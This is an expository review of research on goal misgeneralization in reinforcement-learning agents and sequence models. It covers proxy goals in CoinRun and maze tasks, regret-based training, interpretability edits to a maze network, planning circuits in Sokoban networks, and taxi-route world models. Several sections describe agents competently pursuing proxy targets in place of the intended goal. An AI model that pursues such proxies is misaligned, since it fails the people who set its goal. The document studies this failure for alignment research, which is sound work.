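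Shimi was right about the maze, because a rule of moving up and right would run into dead ends. A mouse that reliably gets to the corner must often move down or left. Reaching the corner therefore takes some navigational skill, and "go to the corner" predicts the mouse's behaviour in a new maze better than any list of preferred directions. By 2022 the researchers had dropped the term "action space proxies" and described the CoinRun proxy as a direction and the maze proxy as a location. Both descriptions leave open whether the network compares routes, which researchers later studied by looking inside a cheese-seeking network.

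### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues' agent in the coloured-spheres task learned to follow a moving partner that knew the right order of the spheres. In training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, and the agent learned to remember the order after the partner had gone. The agent got no reward for following, although an extra training task had it predict where the partner was.

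The agent played 100 episodes with each type of partner, in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres and randomly generated obstacles. With the misleading partner, which never vanished, it scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information to detect the mistake. The intended behaviour was to follow the partner until the first penalty and then explore.

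Nobody designed the agent to fail in this way, so it is better evidence than the coin and cheese examples that such failures arise by themselves. Shah and colleagues say that most of their other examples were built to show the effect, and so are weak evidence of how common it is.

Because the partner kept moving, the agent couldn't have been following a plan fixed at the start of the episode. But the partner also showed it a way round each obstacle, so an agent that only kept close to its partner would get through an unfamiliar layout without finding a route itself. An experimenter could test whether the agent can find its own route by letting the partner pass through a wall that stops the agent, and seeing whether the agent goes round.

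Another of their experiments changed only the length of the episodes. On a 14 by 14 grid, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. A shield earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. When run for 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after they had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

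The agents trained on short episodes pursued apples as well as shields. They collected fewer shields than an agent pursuing only shields would have, but more than one pursuing only apples, and Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a spectrum between the two goals. If an experimenter blocked the way to a shield, such an agent might therefore go for an apple instead, which would not show that it was unable to find another way to the shield.

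In a third case the agent kept learning throughout, with no separate test. It earned reward by chopping down trees on a grid that held up to ten, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. With one tree left, a new one appeared about every 12 steps, but with none left, only about once in a million steps. As the agent became better at chopping, it cleared the grid in most copies of the environment. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave a few trees standing. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back, so continued learning could not correct the agent's target.

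### Training on levels that expose the proxy

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels worked because some of those levels then distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalised this idea in 2025. They call a level distinguishing, for some amount C, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible value for the intended goal. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α during training to β afterwards. The risk that the agent pursues the proxy is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

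Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and one training level in 100 is distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on 99 levels and loses at most 1 on the other, so its average loss is at most 0.01. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best average, this agent passes. If every later level is distinguishing with C = 0.5, such an agent can lose more than 0.5 on average. The theorem proves that such a policy can pass training, but not that training will find it.

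The remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The shortfall on a level is the regret,

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses levels to maximize the agent's regret while the agent learns to minimize it. If the agent always goes to the corner, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese elsewhere. Once the agent's regret is at most ε on the worst choice of levels, it is at most ε on any other choice, so no shift within that set of levels can make the agent go back to pursuing the corner instead of the cheese.

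It matters that the adversary chooses levels by regret and not simply by low scores. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that chose the levels with the lowest scores. In the cheese maze, it filled about 80 per cent of its store with levels where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese, and the agents learned almost nothing.

They compared three training methods on grid versions of Langosco and colleagues' games. Domain randomisation draws levels at random from a fixed mixture. Prioritised level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and returns to them. ACCEL does the same and also edits stored levels slightly, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 per cent to 10 per cent. "Exact regret" in the table means that a program calculated the best possible score for each level, which would be impractical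 in most real tasks.

| Game | Share needed with random sampling | Results when training sought high regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | About 10% | All versions held up at 1%, and some below that |
| Cheese usually on a dish | About 1% | Held up at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL with exact regret held up at every share tested, but with estimated regret it did worse than random sampling |

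These methods need distinguishing levels, so when the mixture contained none, the adversary succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. The researchers had to know which part of the level to vary, which is harder when nobody has guessed which proxy goal the agent might learn.

Longer training partly substituted for the regret methods. In the dish game, when 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels, agents trained by random sampling gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. When the share was smaller, even 1.5 billion steps didn't reduce pursuit of the dish as much as most of the regret methods had in 200 million.

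In the dish game, the agent's input also strongly affected whether it learned the proxy. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When they encoded each once, all the methods were fairly resistant to the proxy even at small shares. This fits the finding that the seed and the colour channels can determine whether an agent pursues colour or shape. If the proxy and the intended goal explain the training rewards equally well, small differences in how easily the network detects each one can determine which it learns.

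### One route or several

All these results give some evidence about how agents handle new obstacles, because each test level had a layout the agent had not met. An agent that reached the end of a new CoinRun level had got past platforms and enemies in an arrangement it had never seen, though reaching the end earned it no reward. Its pursuit of the proxy therefore didn't depend on a remembered route, and it could use all the skill it had learned in training to reach the wrong place. But the obstacles were of the same kinds as in training, and nobody blocked a route the agent was using.

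Blocking a route in Langosco and colleagues' mazes would not have produced a detour, because the mazes have no loops. Kruskal's algorithm, which builds them, starts with every cell walled off and goes through the walls in random order, removing one only if no path yet connects the cells on either side. Any two cells are therefore joined by only one route that doesn't double back, and a block anywhere on it cuts the mouse off from the corner.

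The lack of loops also makes reaching the corner weaker evidence of planning, because a mouse that simply follows one wall will eventually visit every cell of such a maze. The observed behaviour makes this explanation unlikely, since a wall-following mouse would take a long route and often run into the cheese. The length of the route would show whether the mouse was doing this, but Langosco and colleagues report where the mouse goes and not how far it travels.

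The lack of loops also affected the gem test, because in some mazes the only way to the yellow gem led through the red line. The 89 per cent excludes those cases, since the agent would have touched the red line whichever object it was pursuing. In a maze with loops, the researchers could have seen whether the agent went round the line to reach the gem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made each cell of a 13 by 13 grid a wall with a probability of 25 per cent, which leaves many loops. When the proxy was the top left corner, agents trained with few distinguishing levels earned a high proxy return in new layouts with the cheese elsewhere, meaning that they often reached the corner. A mouse that simply took any open step up or left, and stopped when there was none, would have had trouble doing this. Away from the edges, both steps are blocked with a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the chance of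 getting through 12 such steps is (15/16)¹², or about 46 per cent. Along the top or left edge only one step helps, so the mouse is more likely to get stuck.

This is the best evidence in these experiments that agents go round obstacles to reach a proxy. It is indirect, because the researchers report averages over all layouts and don't separate those in which walls blocked the direct path. An agent can also get round most scattered single walls with a short sidestep, which is much easier than getting out of a pocket. Some agents missed the cheese in a few of the 122 positions tested in one layout, though they collected it from most.

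None of these experiments blocks the route to a learned proxy while leaving another route open. An experimenter could do this in a Kruskal maze by removing one wall, which creates exactly one loop. If the mouse's shortest route to the corner follows one side of the loop, the experimenter can let the mouse start along that side and then close it. The experimenter would place the cheese off both routes so that the mouse doesn't find it by accident.

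Closing a passage on the loop leaves a maze without loops, like the training mazes. If the picture shows the whole maze, a network with no memory then faces a new maze with the mouse partway through it. These agents cope with new mazes, so they would probably turn round and take the other way to the corner. The one unusual feature is that the mouse would be in a dead end, where a well-trained agent seldom goes. A harder test would use an obstacle absent from training, such as a door that opens only from one side, because success in new mazes gives less reason to expect the agent to get past it.

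## A maze-solving network with its target moved, 2023–2025

Langosco and colleagues recorded where their mouse went when they moved the cheese, but not what inside the network determined its choice. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, and several co-workers examined one of the trained networks in detail. During its training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested the network with the cheese placed anywhere in the maze. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others to the top-right corner, and in a few to neither.

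### Cheese or corner

In many mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the agent's route can't show which it prefers. In the rest, the routes to the cheese and the corner start out together and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one such square.

The researchers ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They then tried to predict its choice from features of the maze with a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of reaching the cheese as

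$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}.$$

Here x₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, x₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and x₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The fitted weights b₁ to b₃ were all negative, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was longer. The table shows how often the formula was right on mazes not used to fit it.

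| Distances in the formula | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Cheese to corner, straight line, alone | 77.3% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All except cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| All except decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| All except decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

The position of the cheese relative to the corner is the most useful of the three. The distance between them in steps gave only 73.2 per cent on its own, so the mouse's choice depended more on where the cheese lay in the picture than on the walking distance between the two.

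Mini and colleagues also conclude that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters even after controlling for the number of steps. The evidence for this is weaker. The two distances are closely correlated (0.886), and dropping the straight-line distance lowers the formula's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Peli Grietzer (2023), in *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, reports no loss of accuracy from dropping it in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also fitted the formula to 13 networks with training regions of different sizes, including this one. The weight on this distance was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one, whereas the other two weights were negative for all 13.

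The effect of path length is better established because the team also tested it by editing mazes. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move. Counting arrivals would have favoured short routes even if the mouse were equally inclined to take either, because the network chooses its moves partly at random and a mouse is more likely to complete a short route than a long one.

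### Fixed goals and counted steps

A mouse that only pursued the cheese would go to it in every maze, and one that only pursued the corner would never turn off towards the cheese. A mouse with two fixed goals is more plausible. Suppose it values the cheese at C and the corner at K, and discounts both by γ per step. If the cheese is d steps from the decision square and the corner is k steps away, the mouse should go to the cheese when γᵈC > γᵏK, which is the same as

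$$d-k<\frac{\ln(C/K)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so only the difference in steps should matter. Straight-line distances should have no effect beyond their correlation with steps.

The team's first report, a 2023 forum post by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, contains an example that is hard to reconcile with this rule. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner in one maze, but wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese farther from the corner in another. If the decision square in the second maze was also more steps from the corner, the mouse should have been more willing to take the cheese there under the rule.

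The effect of distance to the corner is less clear statistically. On its own, the number of steps from the decision square to the corner predicted the choice slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". When the formula also included several other distances, a greater distance to the corner made the cheese a more likely choice, as the rule predicts. One commenter on the post found this effect unsurprising, since the mouse would have to work harder to reach the corner. The team regards it as a statistical artefact because its sign changed depending on which other distances were in the formula.

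Grietzer also describes a more complicated fixed goal that might fit the data. The mouse would gain something on every turn from being near the corner, and more from sharing a square with the cheese, and would not know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Grietzer doubts that this explanation would survive a careful test but does not rule it out. The data therefore count against a simple planner that compares step counts, but not against every explanation based on one goal.

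The team prefers to describe the network as having several separate influences, each stronger in situations like those where it earned reward in training, a view they call shard theory. This explains why cheese near the corner attracts the mouse most, since all the training cheese was there. Before the project, Turner had used the theory to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter after controlling for the number of steps, but that effect has the weakest support.

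Another commenter suggested that the mixture of influences arose because the agent was weak, and offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model, would find the cheese more than 90 per cent of the time after the same training. The team replied that their network was already larger than the task required, since one with a quarter as many channels also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Even a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region sometimes went to the corner instead.

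### Editing the cheese's location inside the network

For each picture of the maze, every unit in the network produces a number called its activation. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

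To test what these channels did, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 per cent when it was in a different place. So the channels affect the mouse mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

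The researchers then changed a single activation out of 32,768. They set one position in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at each square in turn and calculated

$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t moves that lead straight there. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares the average was 0.647 with the one edit and 0.695 with an edit in all 11 channels. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step route without a single other move only about 1 per cent of the time, although it could hesitate or step back and still arrive.

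The edit worked best for squares near the route to the top right corner. In the comments on the first post, one of the team estimated offhand that editing the 11 channels succeeded about 50 per cent of the time for the top left and 14 per cent for the bottom right. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so the network must also detect the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

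A second method used whole patterns of activation. The team ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting it at every step made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Turner (2023), in *Maze-Solving Agents*, made a similar vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a copy in which the open squares reached farther into the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner. The two edits also worked together, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the mouse through partly separate routes in the network. Turner could not explain why adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, or why subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner.

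### A belief or a motive

The team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the first post objected that the channel might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving a shop on someone's map, for example, changes where they walk but not what they want to buy.

The team replied that several channels track the cheese, but each seems to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions, so they do more than represent its location. The team also argued that any motive must consist of simple operations that don't look like a motive when examined individually, and that changing where the network locates the cheese is part of changing its cheese-seeking. The commenter answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans, and the team agreed.

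The experiments fit the commenter's reading better. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector did nothing, as expected if the network could already detect the cheese, whereas a stronger motive should have made the mouse go farther for it. The corner vector is also ambiguous, because it might signal an open path into the corner. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the cheese vector and removing the cheese had different effects, so the vector can't be only a record of the cheese's location.

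### Detours as a measure of value

Turner's team also proposed using detours to find out which proxies an agent values. The agent chooses these detours rather than being forced into them by a wall. An experimenter places several things that accompanied reward in training so that approaching one takes the agent away from another, and varies their distances. If the agent goes out of its way for something, it must value that thing to some extent, because the detour takes extra steps. If it never does so, it doesn't value it. The longest detour the agent accepts for something would then measure how much it values it.

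The proposal works well as a yes-or-no test on these networks. Turner reports that the network trained with cheese always in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, although it collected cheese throughout training. The network trained with cheese in a two-by-two region rarely does. By this test, the first network values the corner and not the cheese, and the one Mini and colleagues studied values both.

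The longest accepted detour works less well as a measurement because it changes with the cheese's position. The mouse accepted a four-square detour in one maze and refused a two-square detour in another. An experimenter would have to report a value for each position, or keep the distance to the corner fixed while varying the length of the detour.

It is also uncertain how much the mouse gives up by making the detour. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so a mouse that turns off for cheese never reaches the corner. If nothing in the network represents the end of the episode, as in Grietzer's alternative goal, the detour counts only as extra steps, and the same choice implies a smaller value for the cheese.

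Failure to notice the cheese is unlikely to be the whole reason the mouse refuses a detour, since channel 55 tracks the cheese in different parts of the maze. When Mini and colleagues copied in the activations from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse ignored the location they indicated. The information about the cheese was present halfway through the network but had little effect on the mouse's move.

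### A wall added during an episode

This network has no memory and its input shows the whole maze, so adding a wall partway through an episode has the same effect as giving it a new maze. It can't persist with an old route, as Thorndike's chickens did, or replace an old plan, because it stores neither.

The network's lack of memory also makes it easy to study. The team calculated the probability of each move from every open square and drew the results as arrows over the maze. Each drawing shows everything the mouse might do in that maze, and redrawing it with a wall added shows how the mouse would respond to the wall. The drawings can also reveal a target that changes as the mouse moves. In one maze, the mouse headed for the corner from only three squares north of the cheese. Grietzer weakly suspects that the mouse's priorities shift with its position, in which case no description with a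 fixed target would fit it well.

### Networks that store a plan

An added wall is a different kind of test for a network that carries a plan from one step to the next. Researchers have found such plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. The networks learn only from reward and have no built-in world model. They use a design from Guez and colleagues (2019) that keeps a memory of earlier steps and repeats its calculation three times before each move.

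Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and which way. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

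The researchers then edited the network's plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to walk to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. In effect, this blocked the short route inside the network but left it open on the board. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with random patterns of similar size.

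| Layer edited | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the patterns determine what the network does. The edits covered only the start of the long route, so the network filled in the rest itself. The random patterns also succeeded fairly often, though very unevenly, which suggests that almost any disturbance was sometimes enough to push the network off the short route.

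Bush and colleagues also changed the board itself partway through an episode, which never happened in training. When they added a wall across an obvious route between a box and a target, the decoded plan at first ran through the blocked square, then switched to another route. In other levels they removed a wall, and the plan changed to include the better route this opened. These are the closest cases so far to replanning by a deep network with fixed weights, because the old plan was visible before the wall appeared. But they are a few examples on hand-designed levels, with no success rate, so they don't show how reliably the network recovers.

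Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how a similar network revises a plan. They found that 59 of its 96 memory channels held planned moves, usually in one direction per channel. A high value at a square means that the box or player there should move in that channel's direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent.

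The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, about one square at a time. A route that runs into a wall causes negative values in the channel. The same connections that extended the route carry these values back along it, erasing its last few squares. If the erasing reaches a fork, the other branch is no longer weaker and can grow instead. Where two routes for one box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

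In one large level, the network planned a route backwards from a target. The route went straight on at a fork, turned, and hit a wall. Negative values then spread from the wall back to the fork, and the other branch connected to the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this on plans from 512 levels, and the neighbouring part of the plan stayed intact in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that store moves far ahead and 48.9 per cent for channels that store the next few moves.

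The network's preference for short routes is a side effect of this process. In one test, the researchers gave it two partly built routes to the same target, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network takes whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter, and its stored plan doesn't record length. Someone who only watched it play would probably conclude that it compares route lengths.

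The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on much larger boards its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. It solved zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15, but multiplying the weights that maintain its memory by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25 by 25. So a network that replans well around a nearby wall may fail on a long detour through a lack of capability, only because its plan fades before it is complete.

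Taufeeque and colleagues call their network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. That reasonably describes how it builds and prunes routes, and they found similar structures in four more networks that they trained separately. But they studied only one design and one game, and still can't explain why small changes to an obstacle sometimes change which plan the network follows. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory. That weakens the Turner team's argument that search is too awkward for a convolutional network like the one controlling the mouse, although Mini and colleagues found only a location represented in that network, not a route. The Sokoban networks were planning to put boxes on the correct targets, so these experiments give no direct evidence about replanning towards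 a wrong one.

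## Detours for a model trained on taxi routes, 2024–2026

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models only to predict the next turn of routes through Manhattan, whereas the Sokoban networks had learned from reward. The researchers then forced the models to take other turns. Many of the routes failed, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned an incoherent map. But when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of the same models, they found a good map.

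### Manhattan as lists of turns

The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training route is a line of text with an origin, a destination, a list of directions such as N or SE, and an end marker. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Given the text so far, they assign a probability to each possible next turn. To produce a route, the researchers take the most probable turn, add it to the text and repeat. The input never includes a street map, so a model can learn the layout only from the routes.

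Vafa and colleagues built three sets of routes, each route at most 100 turns long. The shortest-path set has 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride. For the noisy set of 31 million, they added random traffic delays to the streets before calculating the shortest routes. The random-walk set has 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal turns, and the destination is wherever the walk stops.

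The test used origin-destination pairs that were absent from training. All three models produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible.

### Forcing a different turn

At each step of the detour test, there was a set probability that the researchers would replace the model's turn with either a random legal turn or the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The replacement always left a route to the destination within the 100-turn limit. The model then continued from the taxi's new position. The table shows the share of routes that were valid.

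| Training routes | Replacement turn | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
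| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model handled detours even worse than its 69 per cent success rate in the 1 per cent column suggests. Its held-out routes average about 38 turns, so with a 1 per cent chance of replacement at each turn, about 0.99³⁸, or 68 per cent, would contain no replaced turns. The model must therefore have failed on nearly every route that contained at least one.

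Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. They retrained a model on the shortest paths and measured 0.692 over 1,000 trials with 1 per cent random detours. They also trained models to predict several turns ahead and to match those predictions to the models' own later internal states. The best of these models reached only 0.733.

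Shortest-path data never contains a wrong turn, whereas most turns in a random walk don't lead toward any particular destination. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the models. Model size doesn't explain it, because the noisy-path and random-walk models both had 1.5 billion parameters. The amount of training doesn't explain it either, because the noisy-path model processed more text in total, counting repeats.

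Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games played legally to the end in 66 per cent of games when 1 per cent of its moves were random, but in only 5 per cent of games when 10 per cent were random. A model trained on artificial games with varied moves played legally to the end in at least 97 per cent of games at every rate of random moves tested.

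The training routes also affect how a model represents space. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 4 by 4 grids whose squares had new names in every example, so a model had to work out each layout from a walk in its input. A model trained to continue random walks predicted legal steps on unfamiliar 5 by 5 grids 98.3 per cent of the time. A model trained to find shortest paths was perfect on its own task but completed only 3.6 per cent of the routes straight across a 5 by 5 grid.

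Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the models' internal records of past directions at different depths. From layer 8 of 12 onward, the random-walk model no longer needed them, which suggests it had already computed its position. The shortest-path models depended on them at every layer. But the random-walk model never had to find a route to a goal, so its better map isn't evidence that it would plan better detours.

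### Replaced turns and closed streets

The taxi test displaces the taxi but leaves every street open, so a model could go round the block and take its original turn. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) instead quotes Vafa describing the test as closing 1 per cent of the streets, which cut accuracy to 67 per cent.

A real closure would be harder in some ways, because the model's input does not show which streets are open and the closed street would remain in whatever map its weights hold. But a closure would affect only the routes that used that street, while replacement at a high rate repeatedly pushes the taxi off course. By the usual definition, replacement is a perturbation test, though it is still relevant to detours because an agent forced off its route has to find another way to the same place.

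### Why the routes seemed to imply a bad map

Before testing detours, Vafa and colleagues showed that predicting a legal next turn nearly every time is weak evidence that a model has a map. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time.

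Their compression measure tests whether a model treats two different routes to the same place alike. The researchers take two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, then sample 30 continuations after one of them. The pair passes only if every turn in every continuation also has a probability above 1 per cent after the other route.

The distinction measures test whether a model tells different places apart. Some continuations are legal from one place but not from another. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts only from the place where they are legal. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

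| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A perfect map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that did best on these measures also handled detours best, which supported the inference that a poor map had caused the failures. However, the random-walk model's results depend on the 1 per cent threshold. With a threshold of one in a million, its compression score rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11.

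The researchers also drew the map implied by a model's routes, adding a false street wherever a route made an impossible turn. The random-walk model's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The model's errors were therefore not random, but a model with a good map would also make non-random errors if it mistook its position on that map.

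### The map inside the random-walk model

Beckmann and colleagues tested this possibility in the 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model. To get a characteristic pattern for each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position on new rides at least 90 per cent of the time.

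To test whether the model used the patterns, the researchers placed the taxi one move from its destination, then replaced the pattern for its position with that of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The model's next turn was correct for the false position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when they used patterns from random intersections and none when they made no edit.

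The model's activations encode the streets too, though less completely. For each direction of travel, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations which intersection a move would lead to. The classifiers were right for 89.2 per cent of the legal moves at intersections left out of their training. The activations also encode which turns are legal, and the researchers recovered the exact set for 99.4 per cent of intersections.

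### The goal compass

Beckmann and colleagues found that the model represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination separately from its map and its position. They call this representation a goal compass. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by this bearing and averaged the activations in each group, after removing most of the effect of the intersection itself. The compass has two axes, each a weighted sum of the 16 averages. The weights are the cosines of the groups' bearings for one axis and the sines for the other.

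Projecting the activations at a new moment onto each axis gives two coordinates, and the angle they define estimates the bearing. The median error was 18.1 degrees, whereas guessing would be off by 90 degrees on average.

When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing at every move, the taxi went roughly that way. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent, although more than 99 per cent of the moves were still legal. Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no effect.

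A model can lose track of where its destination is and still follow streets as well as before. Its behavior would look a little like goal misgeneralization, but the model would not be heading anywhere in particular. Competent movement that misses the intended goal is therefore not enough to show that an agent is pursuing another one.

The compass also means that a successful detour need not involve planning. None of the mechanisms that Beckmann and colleagues describe compares routes. The model favours turns that are legal where it is and turns that point towards the destination, and together these preferences can bring a displaced taxi back on course. Similar steering might explain how Banino and colleagues' agent used newly opened doors. Such steering would fail in a pocket, but a taxi in the middle of a mostly regular grid rarely meets one.

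The model takes indirect routes to the destination because it learned from random walks. Rides that ended at the destination were on average 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. Changing a single direction in the model's activations cut this to 1.26 times, while the share of rides that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent.

### Losing track of position

The model identifies its position mostly from its own recent estimates. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current intersection with 99.8 per cent accuracy on rides of 27 to 34 moves. Accuracy fell to 14.8 per cent when they erased the position information from earlier steps, but only to 91.7 per cent when they kept it for the last six steps. Erasing the average pattern for each past move had little effect.

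This running estimate is vulnerable because the model stores more than 4,500 intersection patterns in 1,600 numbers, so the patterns have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap does no harm when the signal for the true intersection is strong. When that signal weakens, noise can make the pattern for a different intersection the most active, and the model then favours turns that are legal there. When the researchers pushed the model towards a wrong intersection, up to 48 per cent of its turns became illegal, and every one of those turns was legal at the wrong intersection.

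Most of the model's mistakes about a taxi's position have no visible effect, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The model can still choose a legal turn and recover the right position a few moves later. The number of illegal turns therefore understates how often the model has the position wrong.

### Ten thousand detour rides

Beckmann and colleagues ran the detour test in its hardest setting, in which the experimenter imposes the lowest-ranked legal turn 75 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 rides, the model stopped at the destination in 63.6 per cent, made an illegal move in 25.6 per cent and stopped somewhere else in 10.7 per cent. The model did somewhat better in this larger sample than in the test by Vafa and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 51 per cent for the same setting, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

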